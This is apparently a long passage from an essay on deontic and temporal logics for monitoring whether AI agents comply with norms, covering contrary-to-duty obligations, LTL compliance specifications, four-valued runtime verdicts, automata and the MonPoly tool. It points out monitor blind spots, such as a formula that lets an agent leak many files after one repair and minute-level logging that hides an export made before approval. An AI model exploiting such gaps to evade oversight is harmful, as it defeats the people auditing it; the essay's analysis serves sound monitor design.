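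The loss is fairly small for a monitor. The events it reads have already happened and are therefore settled, so norm C comes into force as soon as an unapproved export appears in the trace.

A more serious problem is that the ranking doesn't guarantee that a person's other duties still hold after a violation. Prakken and Sergot imagine someone who ought to attend a neighbour's birthday party and later pay their taxes. If they miss the party, they must still pay their taxes, but the definition doesn't guarantee that they do so in the best of the remaining worlds. The ranking would need to keep worlds with one violation as close as possible to worlds with none. Prakken and Sergot tried to add this condition and concluded that the standard techniques were inadequate for this.

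The same weakness hides conflicts between norms. Suppose a cottage has three rules with no exceptions: there must be no dog, there must be a sign if there is a dog, and there must be no sign. These rules are consistent under the Hansson-Lewis definition, because the ban on signs only describes the best worlds, which have no dogs. Prakken and Sergot think there is a natural reading on which the rules conflict, and that reading is the right one for a company. If one norm says never to delete customer data and norm C says to delete the copy after an unapproved export, the company would want to know about the conflict before the first leak.

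### Giving duties times

The promise to help on Friday suggests a simpler remedy, which is to track when each duty is in force. On Monday, you ought not to apologise on Saturday, because you ought to keep the promise and would then have nothing to apologise for. Once you have broken the promise on Friday, you ought to apologise on Saturday. These duties don't conflict because they are in force at different times.

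Temporal deontic logics make this precise with a branching tree of possible histories, in which the histories still open at a given moment are those that share the actual past. Once Friday has passed and you have broken your promise, the histories in which you kept it are no longer open, and the best of the remaining ones contain an apology. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Rönnedal's (2018) version, which combines times with dyadic obligation, as very attractive. This version also avoids the pragmatic oddity.

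Chisholm's original story fits this less neatly. Jones would tell his neighbours he is coming before he sets out. At that point he can still go, and he ought to tell them. If he then stays at home, they will wait for help that isn't coming. Adding times to the duties removes the contradiction, but it doesn't give Jones the third sentence's advice, not to tell them if he isn't going, while he can still follow it.

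Attaching times to the statements doesn't help when the violation and the secondary duty occur at the same time. The standard test is another set of cottage rules: there must be no dog; if there is no dog, there must be no sign; and if there is a dog, there must be a sign. The test also assumes that there is a dog. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy proves that these four statements are inconsistent in many temporal systems, even when each has a time attached. The inconsistency seems to arise without the rules about the sign, because in those systems whatever is true now is settled, and whatever is settled is obligatory. So if there is a dog, there ought to be a dog, which contradicts the first rule.

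In van Eck's 1982 system, only the past counts as settled, and according to Prakken and Sergot the system represents the gentle murder example consistently. But it does so through its dyadic operator, which would work equally well without times.

| Example | When the secondary duty applies | Do times remove the contradiction? |
|---|---|---|
| Broken promise, then apology | After the violation | Yes |
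| Unapproved export, then deletion | After the violation | Yes |
| Jones and his neighbours | Before the violation | Yes, but without useful advice to Jones |
| Gentle murder; white fence; encrypted export | At the same moment | No |
| Dog and sign | At the same moment | No |

Norm C is therefore easy to state in logic, as is any duty to repair, report or compensate. The difficulty arises with duties about *how* to commit a violation.

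### Treating the secondary duty as an exception

A *defeasible* rule applies unless something overrides it, as "birds fly" applies except to penguins. Several logicians have used such rules for duties that follow a violation. In Bonevac's version (1998), the rule that you ought to apologise after breaking a promise overrides the reasoning that you ought not to apologise, so only the duty to apologise follows.

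Prakken and Sergot raise an objection to this approach that seems to me decisive for monitoring. They add a rule to the fence example that allows a fence if the cottage is by the sea. An owner by the sea with a fence has done nothing wrong, because the ban doesn't apply there. An inland owner with a white fence has obeyed the colour rule but still has to pay any fine for having a fence. If the colour rule defeated the ban, as the seaside rule does, there would be no reason for the fine.

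Van der Torre and Tan (1999), in *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations*, keep defeasible rules but distinguish exceptions from violations. They call the ban *cancelled* if an exception applies and *overshadowed* if a secondary duty applies, in which case the ban remains in force and the owner is violating it. Exceptions affect how their logic ranks worlds by normality, and violations affect how it ranks them by goodness. The logic treats a failure to do what one ought as a violation unless a more specific obligation overrides the original one, so that criminals have few opportunities to pass off their crimes as exceptional circumstances.

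In these terms, a supervisor's approval cancels norm M for that file, while notifying the data officer and deleting the copy repair a violation of it. The drawback is the amount of computation this can take, because one of the definitions of a valid conclusion requires checking the premises in every possible order, and ten premises have 3,628,800 orders.

### Obligations as constraints in answer set programming

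The 2025 approach by Gupta and colleagues is much closer to a program one could run. It uses *answer set programming* (ASP), in which a programmer writes rules and a solver finds the sets of statements that satisfy them. Each set, called an *answer set*, represents one possible world. ASP has two kinds of negation: "-p" means that p is false, and "not p" means that there is no proof of p.

Gupta and colleagues translate OB p ("p is obligatory") as a constraint that rejects any answer set without p. Because a constraint can't add p to an answer set, the program never infers from Jones's obligation to go that he does go.

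Written this way, Jones's duty to go would rule out every world where he stays at home, so the program would have no answer once we added the fact that he did. They therefore write the duty as a rule that no longer applies if the program can prove that Jones doesn't go. If the solver can choose whether he goes and whether he tells, two worlds are possible: he does both, or he does neither. Adding the fact that he doesn't go leaves only the second, and there is no contradiction. The example of the dog and the sign, which the temporal systems couldn't handle, is no harder, since the answer contains a sign if there is a dog.

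This is a simple method that works for deciding what to do next, but I have two reservations about it as an account of norms. The first is that OB(q → p) and q → OB p become the same constraint. Gupta and colleagues say the two differ in which world q is evaluated in, but the program doesn't record that difference.

The basic encoding drops a duty both when someone violates it and when an exception applies. In one example, a rule against eating with one's fingers is dropped when the host serves asparagus. A guest who eats asparagus by hand has done nothing wrong, whereas Jones, who should have gone and didn't, has. The encoding doesn't mark this difference, so the answer "Jones doesn't go and doesn't tell" looks as innocent as "Jones goes and tells". A more explicit version includes a statement that becomes true when the program ignores the obligation. A monitor could report that statement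 as a violation, provided that the programmer used a different one for exceptions.

### The "otherwise" operator

In *Logic of Violations*, Governatori and Rotolo (2006) instead write the primary and secondary duties as a single norm. The formula a ⊗ b means a is obligatory and, if the bearer violates a, then b is obligatory and makes up for the violation. One can read ⊗ as "otherwise". The formula resembles "a or b", except that the order matters because doing a is better than doing b.

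The main rule for building such norms, in its simplest form, is:

- from "given Γ, a is obligatory" and "given Δ and ¬a, b is obligatory", infer "given Γ and Δ, a ⊗ b".

Here Γ and Δ are any further conditions, and "export" means an unapproved export. The ban on exporting and the duty to delete the copy after a violation combine into ¬export ⊗ delete. If the agent must also have the disk wiped when it fails to delete the copy, the chain becomes ¬export ⊗ delete ⊗ wipe. The duty to notify the data officer forms a separate chain, ¬export ⊗ notify, and the agent has to satisfy both chains.

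A situation is *ideal* for a norm if the agent hasn't violated it, *sub-ideal* if the agent has violated the primary duty but fulfilled a reparation, and *non-ideal* otherwise. If an agent exports a file despite a ban, then deletes the copy and notifies the officer, its situation is sub-ideal. These categories are close to the distinction between strong and weak compliance, which Governatori later helped to formulate for traces. Unlike a defeated rule, the ban on exporting remains visible as the first item in the chain.

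Chisholm's sentences don't produce a contradiction here. The first and third combine into go ⊗ ¬tell, and the second applies only if Jones goes. No rule lets us infer "Jones must tell" from "Jones must go" and "if he goes, he must tell". In SDL, that inference produced one of the two contradictory obligations.

The rule's weakness is that it treats every duty triggered by a violation as compensation for that violation. If a company's only secondary norm were to record each unapproved export in an incident register, an agent that exported a file without approval and then recorded it would count as having compensated for the export. The company can't correct this within the logic, because Governatori and Rotolo leave the meaning of ¬(a ⊗ b) open, so there is no way to state that b does not compensate for a violation of a. It is safer to let whoever writes the norms declare which duties compensate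 for which violations, as in the classification by Hashmi, Governatori and Wynn.

The operator may also be less novel than it looks. Lang's *A Reduction in Violation Logic* shows that a substantial part of the family of logics built around the operator can be translated into classical modal logic.

### Duties triggered by acts and duties triggered by violations

"If there is a fence, it must be white" could be a rule about how all fences must look. It could also be a rule only for people who have broken the ban on fences, in which case a permitted fence by the sea can be any colour. Hatschka and colleagues read it the second way.

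The first kind of duty is triggered by an act or state, and the second by the violation of a norm in force. Confusing them can do real damage. A privacy law may order an organisation to destroy data that it collected unlawfully, but this must not oblige it to destroy data that it collected lawfully. Norm C has the same structure, and one could easily get it wrong:

- **Triggered by the act**: □(export(f) → ◇≤24 delete(f))
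- **Triggered by the violation**: □((export(f) ∧ ¬◆approve(f)) → ◇≤24 delete(f))

In the original log, the agent makes an approved export at hour 5. The first formula requires it to delete the copy by hour 29, but norm K requires it to keep the copy until hour 725, so it would have to violate one of them. Under the second formula, the duty to delete never arises.

Hatschka and colleagues also use ASP, but with weak constraints, which can be violated for a penalty. They get the right result for the seaside fence by writing the exception into both the ban and the rule about colour. But their general method for duties after a violation makes a second action obligatory whenever the agent doesn't perform a first one, without checking that the first was obligatory. That check wouldn't be easy to add, because their encoding rules out every answer set that contains a violation, meaning one where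 an action is obligatory and the agent doesn't take it.

Copying each exception into the secondary norm works for a cottage with three rules, but it is error-prone in a longer rulebook. Norm C copies the condition of norm M. Suppose the company later amends M to allow court-ordered exports but forgets to amend C. An agent that makes such an export without a supervisor's approval would then comply with M, but C would still require it to delete the copy.

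It would be better for C to refer to M directly and take effect when the monitor reports that the agent has violated M for that file. The exceptions would then be in one place. But the monitor would have to reach a verdict on M before it could determine whether C applied. An automaton can do this by changing state when the violation occurs.

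## Can temporal logic express norms at all?

The formulas for norms A, M, C and K have no symbol for obligation. Guido Governatori, one of the two logicians who developed the "otherwise" operator, argues in *Thou Shalt is not You Will* that linear temporal logic (LTL) might not be suitable for norms. He accepts that LTL can describe sequences of actions but doubts whether it can represent duties in a conceptually sound way.

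His argument rests on a short fictional privacy act, based on Australian privacy law:

1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. Destroying unlawfully collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the unlawful collection.
3. Nobody may collect medical information without permission to collect personal information.

Under the act's definitions, no information is both personal and medical. Suppose a company without a court order collects both kinds and then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying the personal information excuses having collected it. But the company never had permission to collect personal information, so it had no permission to collect medical information either, and nothing excuses that second violation. Governatori presented the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors,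 and they all agreed that collecting the medical information was illegal.

### Obligation as "always" and permission as "eventually"

The bans in the act are maintenance obligations, so Governatori translates "p is obligatory" as □p, meaning that p always holds. An action is permitted if there is no obligation to the contrary, so "p is permitted" becomes ¬□¬p. This is equivalent to ◇p, which means that p happens sooner or later.

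A first attempt along these lines fails for two reasons. First, if there is a court order, the ban □¬personal contradicts the permission ◇personal. Governatori fixes this by making the ban conditional on the absence of an order. Second, the excuse in section 2 should apply when the company has violated the ban. In this translation a violation would be □¬personal ∧ personal, which means that the company collects no personal information from now on and is collecting it now. That can never be true, so the excuse never applies.

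He therefore gives the "otherwise" operator a temporal definition. The formula φ ⊗ ψ is true if φ holds at every step, or if φ fails at some step and ψ holds then or later. The act becomes:

- **N1**: ¬order → (¬personal ⊗ destroy)
- **N2**: order → ◇personal
- **N3**: □¬personal → □¬medical
- **N4**: ◇personal → ◇medical

In one possible run, there is no court order, and the company collects both kinds of information at step 1 and destroys the personal information at step 2. N1 is true because the destruction follows the collection. N2 is true because there is no order. N3 is true because its condition, that the company never collects personal information, is false. N4 is true because the company collects both kinds. All four formulas are true at every step of the run, although the company has broken section 3.

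The fault is mainly in N3, which should forbid collecting medical information whenever collecting personal information is forbidden. As written, it means that if personal information is never collected, medical information is never collected. A company can therefore escape the ban on collecting medical information by breaking the ban on collecting personal information.

### Sorting runs instead of translating duties

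Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the argument only shows that "always" and "eventually" are bad translations of "obligatory" and "permitted". They don't translate the duties at all. Instead, they write one formula for each class of run. With ∨ for "or", and leaving out one redundant condition, the formulas are:

- **Fully compliant**: □(order ∨ (¬personal ∧ ¬medical))
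- **Weakly compliant**: ◇(¬order ∧ personal) ∧ □((¬order ∧ personal) → ◇destroy) ∧ □(¬order → ¬medical)
- **Violating**: ◇(¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬◇destroy)))

They state without proof that every run falls into exactly one class, which is easy to verify. A run is violating if, at some step without an order, the company either collects medical information or collects personal information and never destroys it. In any other run, all three parts of the second formula are true if the company ever collects personal information without an order, and the first formula is true if it never does. So every run belongs to at least one class. No run belongs to two, because the first formula rules out any collection without an order, which the other two classes require, and the second formula rules out both kinds of violation. "Weakly compliant" is narrower here than in the classification by Hashmi,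 Governatori and Wynn, where it also covers runs without violations.

The run that caused the problem is violating, because the company collects medical information without an order. N1–N4 also give wrong results on runs that Governatori doesn't discuss. The table shows four runs, with N1–N4 evaluated at every step, as Governatori evaluates them.

| Run | Under the act | False among N1–N4 | Class under the three formulas |
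|---|---|---|---|
| No order; company collects both kinds, destroys the personal data | Violation | None | Violating |
| No order; company collects and destroys personal data only | Weakly compliant | N4 | Weakly compliant |
| Order throughout; company collects nothing | Compliant | N2 | Fully compliant |
| Order arrives; company then collects both kinds once and keeps them | Compliant | N1, N2 | Fully compliant |

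In the second run, N4 is false because the company did not collect medical information. Together, N3 and N4 imply that a company collects one kind of information at some point if and only if it collects the other at some point. Governatori notices this and calls it harmless for his purpose, but it makes the formulas reject a run that the act excuses. In the third run, N2 makes a permitted action obligatory.

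The fourth run matters most for AI agents. The company waits for a court order before collecting, but N1 is false until the order arrives because it tests for the order at one step and for collection at that step and all later ones. A norm of the same form would be false before hour 3 for an agent that waited until then for approval and exported the file at hour 5. Norm M avoids this problem by testing for approval at the moment of export.

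These failures all come from the translation, so they do not strengthen the case against LTL. Governatori calls his translation naive but extremely intuitive, and argues that ◇ is the natural choice for permission if a permission is the absence of an obligation to the contrary. That follows if obligation is □. But □p describes what happens, so it is false whenever somebody breaks the rule, even though the obligation still exists.

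The three formulas don't fully capture the act, which requires the company to destroy the data *before accessing it*. ◇destroy is true even if the company reads the data first. Alechina and colleagues suggest using ¬read U destroy instead, and add that a real law would set a time limit. Both the second and third formulas need these changes. If only one is changed, some runs will belong to two classes or to none.

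### Several violations and one repair

Alechina and colleagues rewrite φ ⊗ ψ in standard LTL as □φ ∨ ◇(¬φ ∧ ◇ψ). The second disjunct requires only that *some* violation be followed by a repair, which is a flaw in the definition of ⊗ that doesn't show up in the original example.

Suppose a company without an order collects personal information at step 1 and destroys it at step 2, then collects more at steps 5 and 9 and keeps it. The formula ¬personal ⊗ destroy is true at the start of the run because steps 1 and 2 are enough to satisfy it, even though the company never repaired its violations at steps 5 and 9. The formula for violating runs covers this case correctly.

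LTL normally evaluates a formula at the first step of a run, and *Thou Shalt is not You Will* defines truth in a run the same way. But Governatori tests his example by evaluating the formulas at every step, which removes the flaw. At step 5 the company has just violated the ban and no destruction follows, so the formula is false there. In general, □(φ ⊗ ψ) is equivalent to □(¬φ → ◇ψ), so it requires every violation to be followed by a repair. If a programmer copied the operator into a monitor without the □, the monitor would let an agent leak any number of files after cleaning up once.

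Even with the □, one repair can count for several violations. If the company unlawfully collects data about two people and then destroys one person's data, "destroy" is true and both collections count as repaired. The formula for weakly compliant runs has the same weakness, but Norm C avoids it because the same file f appears in both the violation and the repair.

### Obligations and compliance

Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni partly support both sides of the dispute in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that no LTL formula can both represent an obligation, as OB p does in deontic logic, and be true in exactly the runs that comply with it.

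Suppose a run complies with an obligation, so the formula for the obligation is true in that run. The negation of the obligation is a permission, which nobody can violate, so the run also complies with the negation. The formula and its negation must then both be true in the same run, which is a contradiction.

This result is correct, but it would hold for any logic that evaluates formulas on runs and has ordinary negation, not just temporal logic. It shows that compliance behaves differently from truth.

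What LTL can provide is a *compliance specification*, a formula that is true in exactly the runs that comply with a norm. For "p is obligatory when q", it is □(q → p). Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, extend this to obligations with deadlines. They use the operator "release", where φ R ψ means that ψ holds up to and including the first step at which φ holds, or forever if φ never does. If q triggers the obligation and d is the deadline, the formulas are:

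- **Maintenance**: □(q → (d R p))
- **Achievement**: □(q → (p R ¬d))

The achievement formula is true when the deadline never arrives, even if the agent never acts, which is the familiar problem with duties that lack a real deadline. It also requires the agent to act strictly before the deadline. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2018), in *Norm Specification and Verification in Multi-Agent Systems*, instead define a violation as reaching the deadline when the agent is not acting and has not acted since the obligation arose. An agent can therefore still comply at the deadline itself, which matches the "≤48" in norm A. Their definition refers only to the present and the past, so later events cannot change whether a step is a violation.

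When a single specification combines a primary and a secondary duty, one of them usually has no effect. Neufeld and colleagues show that the secondary duty makes no difference if the formula requires full compliance, because an agent that never violates the primary duty never triggers it. If the formula requires only weak compliance, the primary duty makes no difference in most cases. An agent trained on the weak version of norms M and C could export anything, as long as it notified the data officer and deleted the copy each time.

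This is a serious problem for someone who needs a single training target, but much less so for a monitor, which can evaluate M and C separately and report that the agent violated M and complied with C. The three formulas for the privacy act similarly classify an excused violation separately from full compliance.

### Working out which norms apply

Governatori anticipated part of the reply. He concedes that his paradox shows only that one translation into LTL fails, not that LTL itself does, since someone could collect all the compliant runs and derive formulas from them. He considers this useless because people would first have to work out which norms apply when, and which runs violate them. Also, if the formulas come from the system's own runs, checking the system against them will always succeed, which makes the check uninformative.

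The second reason doesn't apply to Alechina and colleagues, who derived their formulas from the text of the act. Their formulas apply to any run and classify his own example as a violation.

The first reason is correct about how the formulas were derived. Before writing the condition ¬order → ¬medical, somebody had to make a small legal argument that permission to collect personal information comes down to having a court order. But a monitor needs only the result of that argument. People can do the reasoning once, before the agent starts work, and the monitor can then apply the formula to thousands of logs. The objection is stronger if the reasoning was wrong or is now out of date, because the formula doesn't record where the condition came from.

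Software can also do some of this reasoning. In the method Neufeld and colleagues propose, a person writes the norms in *defeasible deontic logic*, which adds an obligation operator to defeasible rules. A program then checks every combination of basic facts, using a theorem prover to find those in which something is obligatory but not true. The compliance specification forbids all these "bad states".

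The privacy act without its excuse involves three basic facts (order, personal and medical), which give eight combinations. Three of these are bad because the company collects personal information, medical information or both without an order. Forbidding these three gives the formula for fully compliant runs.

The formula in the paper needs a correction to produce this result. It describes each bad state only by the facts that are true in it. The state in which the company collects only personal information, without an order, would therefore yield □¬personal, which also bans collection with an order. The description must also include the facts that are false, which gives □¬(personal ∧ ¬order ∧ ¬medical).

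The method also scales poorly, because each added fact doubles the number of combinations. With 20 facts there are 1,048,576. Since the program runs only once for each set of norms, this may be acceptable for a short policy, but it would not work for a large rulebook.

### Permissions and exceptions as conditions

In LTL, one rule cannot override another, so whoever writes the formula has to put each exception into the condition of the rule it limits. If p is obligatory but the agent may skip it when q holds, the rule becomes "p is obligatory when ¬q". Norm M already has this form, with the supervisor's permission written as ◆approve(f).

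Section 3 of the privacy act is harder because its exception depends on another permission. Alechina and colleagues replace that permission with its legal basis, a court order, which works until the basis changes. If the legislature amended section 1 so that a person's consent also permitted collection, section 3 would still be correct without any edits, but all five occurrences of "order" in the three formulas above would have to become "order ∨ consent". If an editor changes only the parts about personal information, the monitor will report lawful medical collection as a violation.

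It is safer to give each permission a name. With ↔ for "if and only if", one can write:

- □(may_personal ↔ order)
- □(may_medical ↔ may_personal)
- Violation of section 3: ◇(medical ∧ ¬may_medical)

All of this is ordinary LTL. The log doesn't need an entry for may_personal, because the monitor can calculate it from the court orders. After the amendment, only the first line changes. This also meets Governatori's demand that permissions be "first class citizens", without translating them as "eventually".

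In *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*, Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues (2025) combine temporal operators with answer set programming, so that rules can have exceptions. Their translation into LTL represents "p is obligatory" as a new basic fact, separate from p. A violation is a step at which p is obligatory but false. For a restricted class of rules that covers all the examples in their paper, the size of the LTL formula grows only polynomially with the size of the rules.

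The ↔ in the first line makes a court order the *only* basis for the permission. In a defeasible logic, an author can add an exception as a separate rule without changing the old ones, but in LTL the author has to edit the line or translate the whole set of rules again. So the dispute is partly about which language to keep the norms in. A company with more than a few norms should probably write them in a language with exceptions and generate the monitor's formulas from that.

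### When the norms change

Norms can also change during a run. Suppose norm K obliges the agent to keep a copy until hour 725, but at hour 100 the customer validly demands that the agent delete it. The formula for K contains □≤720 ¬delete(f), so a monitor would report the deletion as a violation. An author who foresaw such demands could have written them into the formula as another exception.

The logic of Soldà and colleagues handles this more directly. A duty carries over from each step to the next until its deadline arrives or another rule cancels it. In their example, a person who tests positive must stay in quarantine until they test negative, but the end of a lockdown cancels the duty. The company could likewise add a rule that a valid demand for deletion cancels K.

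Neither approach settles what happens to duties already in force when the company amends a norm. Suppose it shortens the deadline in norm A from 48 hours to 24 while a complaint is 30 hours old. If the new deadline applies to that complaint, the agent is already six hours late, and if it doesn't, the agent has 18 hours left. The company has to decide which deadline applies when it makes the amendment.

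Replacing a monitor's formula is at least quick. By contrast, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan note in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* that their earlier method for training agents to follow norms requires retraining when the norms change.

Some researchers want a language that can also express who is able to change a duty, an ability lawyers call a *power*. For example, a supervisor who can approve an export has a power, because the approval changes what the agent may do. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025) describes eFLINT, a language that can represent powers because it lets actions and events change both facts and norms.

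Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, keep an obligation operator for each agent alongside the temporal operators. In their logic, an agent has a power, roughly, if its action now could change somebody's duties at the next step. For example, a person who has received an offer for a phone can accept it, which creates a duty to pay and a duty to hand over the phone. The logic is *decidable*, meaning a program can always determine whether a formula is valid.

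A monitor would have trouble evaluating such formulas, because they refer to what an agent *could* have done, and a log records only what it did. But the monitor usually doesn't need them. To apply norm M, it has to check that the supervisor approved the export and was entitled to do so. The approval is in the log, and the company can supply a list of people entitled to approve exports.

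## How does a monitor judge an obligation while the agent is still acting?

The formulas for norms A, M, C and K are true or false of whole runs, but a monitor watching a live agent has seen only the beginning of one. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, call the beginning of a run a *good prefix* if every continuation satisfies the formula and a *bad prefix* if none does. Many beginnings are neither, but in a two-valued logic the monitor must still label them true or false. The three verdicts used so far avoid this, with "met" for good prefixes, "violated" for bad ones and "undecided" for the rest.

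The verdict "undecided" is often too coarse, because a monitor may give it both to an agent with no open complaints and to one that is ignoring forty. Bauer and colleagues therefore split it into "presumably true" and "presumably false".

### Four verdicts

De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, define the four verdicts for runs that eventually end. Let π be the trace so far and φ the formula:

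- **Satisfied for good**: π satisfies φ, and so does every continuation of π.
- **Satisfied for now**: π satisfies φ, but some continuation does not.
- **Violated for now**: π does not satisfy φ, but some continuation does.
- **Violated for good**: π does not satisfy φ, and neither does any continuation.

Exactly one verdict applies to any trace. The two "for good" verdicts never change, so the monitor can stop checking the formula once it reaches one of them.

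"Violated for now" means that the formula would be false if the run stopped at this moment. An agent gets this verdict one minute after a complaint arrives, even though it has not violated anything in the sense of Hashmi, Governatori and Wynn. A company that shows these verdicts to its staff should probably label this one "open" instead.

When a run ends, each "for now" verdict becomes final. This suits a business process with a defined last step, but it suits an AI agent less well, because the session might end at hour 20 when the acknowledgement isn't due until hour 48. For norm A, the run has to last until the deadline, even if the conversation is over.

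### From a formula to a monitor

The standard way to compute these verdicts is with a finite automaton, which has a fixed set of states and moves from one to another as it reads each event. Some states are *accepting*, and the automaton for φ finishes in one of them exactly when the trace satisfies φ.

In De Giacomo and colleagues' construction, each state records what the rest of the trace still has to satisfy:

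1. The initial state contains the whole formula.
2. For each possible event, the program works out what remains to be satisfied afterwards. If the formula is "eventually acknowledge", an acknowledgement leaves nothing, and any other event leaves "eventually acknowledge". Each new remainder becomes a new state.
3. A state is accepting if the trace could stop there without making the formula false.
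4. The program repeats this until no new states appear. The number of states is at most exponential in the length of the formula.
5. The result may allow several moves on the same event, so a standard procedure converts it into an automaton with exactly one. The program keeps the dead ends, from which no accepting state is reachable, because they represent violations.

The program then labels every state with a verdict:

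| The state itself | States reachable from it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting | All accepting | Satisfied for good |
| Accepting | At least one not accepting | Satisfied for now |
| Not accepting | At least one accepting | Violated for now |
| Not accepting | None accepting | Violated for good |

The third row corrects a contradiction in the preprint, whose rule for "violated for now" requires both that no accepting state is reachable and that at least one is reachable. The preprint's worked example follows the corrected rule.

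That example uses the formula ○(a → ●b). The operator ○ means that there is a next step and the formula after it holds there, while ● applies only if there is a next step. If a is an export and b a notification, the agent must take at least two actions, and if the second is an export, the third (if there is one) must be a notification. The automaton has five states:

| State | What has happened | Label |
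|---|---|---|
| s₀ | Nothing yet | Violated for now |
| s₁ | One action | Violated for now |
| s₂ | The second action was an export | Satisfied for now |
| s₃ | The second action was not an export, or a notification followed it | Satisfied for good |
| s₄ | Something other than a notification followed the export | Violated for good |

All the hard work happens before the agent starts. During the run, the monitor only looks up the next state and reads its label.

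The automaton for norm M needs only three states for each file. It starts in "satisfied for now". An unapproved export moves it to "violated for good", and an approval moves it to "satisfied for good", because one approval covers every later export of the same file. In the original log this happens at hour 3.

Norm A is harder to monitor because an automaton has no clock. One solution is to add a "tick" event to the trace every hour and have the automaton count the ticks. This takes about fifty states for one complaint, or more than 172,800 if there is a tick every second.

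### Detecting a conflict before anyone breaks a rule

The monitor can also use one automaton for all the norms together, which sometimes detects an unavoidable violation earlier than separate automata would. In a booking example from De Giacomo and colleagues, a customer who pays must eventually get a ticket, and nobody may both get a ticket and cancel. Suppose a customer pays and then cancels. Checked separately, the payment rule is violated for now and the cancellation rule is satisfied for now. But no continuation satisfies both, so the joint automaton reports "violated for good" as soon as the customer cancels.

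An agent might be required to acknowledge every complaint but forbidden to write to customers who have opted out of messages. If a customer complains and then opts out before the agent replies, a monitor that checks both norms together reports a violation immediately, although the agent has done nothing wrong. The company should treat such a report as evidence that its norms conflict.

### How the verdict moves for each kind of obligation

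The table below covers one obligation with content o, in force from step n to step m. Before n, the verdict is normally "satisfied for now", because the event that triggers the obligation may never happen.

| Kind | While in force | Satisfied for good | Violated for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctual | Final verdict at step n | If o holds at n | If o does not hold at n |
| Maintenance | Satisfied for now | When m passes without a lapse | At the first lapse |
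| Achievement, non-preemptive | Violated for now | When o first holds from n onwards | When m passes without o |
| Achievement, preemptive | Violated for now | When o first holds, even before n | When m passes without o |
| Perdurant: o by the deadline d | Violated for now | When o holds by d | When d passes without o |
| Perdurant: o at all | Violated for now | When o holds, even late | When m passes without o, if there is an m |

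A perdurant obligation still binds the agent after its deadline d, so it needs two monitors and therefore two rows. The first monitor's verdict on "o by d" is final once d has passed, so a second monitor is needed to track what the agent is still obliged to do.

A company also has to run a separate monitor for each complaint. A single monitor for "the agent acknowledges every complaint in time" could never reach the verdict "satisfied for good" while new complaints can arrive, and one late acknowledgement would make its verdict "violated for good".

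### Duties without a deadline

The seller's undated duty to hand over a receipt showed why duties to act need deadlines. With the four verdicts, we can prove that on an open-ended run, a monitor never reports a final violation of a duty to act that has no deadline. Adding p to the end of any trace in which the agent has not yet done p gives a longer trace that satisfies ◇p, so the original trace did not permanently violate the duty.

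The same argument works for the standing norm □(q → ◇p), because one p at the end fulfils the duty for every earlier q. This norm can't be permanently satisfied either, since another q might occur with no p after it. Its automaton has two states, each reachable from the other, and the verdict alternates between "satisfied for now" and "violated for now" for as long as the agent runs.

Bauer and colleagues use this formula as their example of a property that is not *monitorable*. A formula is monitorable after a given trace if at least one continuation leads to a final verdict. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (2020) notes that a wide range of formulas fail this test. Whoever writes a norm should also check that a final *violation* is possible, because some monitorable formulas can never produce one. For example, ◇p is monitorable because the agent may do p, but its only possible final verdict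 is favourable.

*Monitoring the Internet Computer*, by Basin, Dietiker and colleagues, describes two ways to repair such duties. The Internet Computer is a platform that runs applications on more than 1,200 machines, organised into groups that each maintain a blockchain.

One fix is to add a generous time limit. Each group should keep adding blocks, normally about one per second, so the monitor reports any gap longer than 80 seconds. A company could likewise measure how long its agent usually takes to acknowledge complaints and set the deadline well above that.

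The other fix is to mark the end of the run. Basin and colleagues check a rule that a machine must eventually recover when its data diverges from that of the other machines in its group, with no deadline specified. Their test runs are finite, so they add an "end" event to each log and report every machine that has not recovered by then. This would work for auditing a retired agent, but not for one still in service.

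### Adding data and time to the logic

Norms A and M apply to any complaint c and any file f, and an ordinary automaton can't handle an unlimited number of names. *Metric first-order temporal logic* (MFOTL) handles them with events that take arguments, such as export(f), and the quantifiers ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there is"). It also has temporal operators with time intervals.

In MFOTL, a log is a sequence of entries, where entry i has a timestamp τᵢ and a finite set of events. Timestamps never decrease, and they eventually exceed any given time. *Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective* adds an interval I to "until", so that α U_I β also requires the time from the current entry to the one where β holds to lie in I. The counterpart for the past is "since". α S_I β is true at entry i if β holds at some entry j ≤ i with τᵢ − τⱼ in I, and α holds at every entry after j, up to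 and including i.

"Eventually within I", written ◇_I p, is short for true U_I p, and "once within I", written ◆_I p, is short for true S_I p. Norms A and M keep their original formulas, with time in hours and the quantifiers written out:

- **A**: □ ∀c. (complaint(c) → ◇[0,48] acknowledge(c))
- **M**: □ ∀f. (export(f) → ◆ approve(f))

### How MonPoly evaluates the norms

MonPoly is a monitor for MFOTL developed at ETH Zurich. According to Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, it takes a list of event types, a formula and a log, and can also read events live. It searches for violations, so the user negates the norm and drops the outer □ and ∀:

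- **Violations of A**: complaint(c) ∧ ¬◇[0,48] acknowledge(c)
- **Violations of M**: export(f) ∧ ¬◆ approve(f)

The output lists each value of c or f that makes the formula true, with the entry where it does so.

MonPoly treats the formula as a tree and evaluates it from the bottom up, with a finite table of values at each node. Temporal operators also keep a table from one entry to the next. For norm M, it does the following at each entry:

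1. Add any newly approved files to the stored table of approved files.
2. Collect the files exported in this entry.
3. Remove those that are in the table of approved files.
4. Report whatever is left.

MonPoly treats all events in one entry as simultaneous, so an approval in the same entry as the export satisfies the rule. If the company's logger groups events by the minute, an agent could export a file a few seconds before the approval without MonPoly detecting the violation.

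Norm A depends on later events, so MonPoly has to store each complaint until it can judge it. The table shows the original log, with the four-valued verdicts beside what MonPoly does.

| Hour | Event | M for this file | A for this complaint | MonPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Complaint | Satisfied for now | Violated for now | Stores the complaint |
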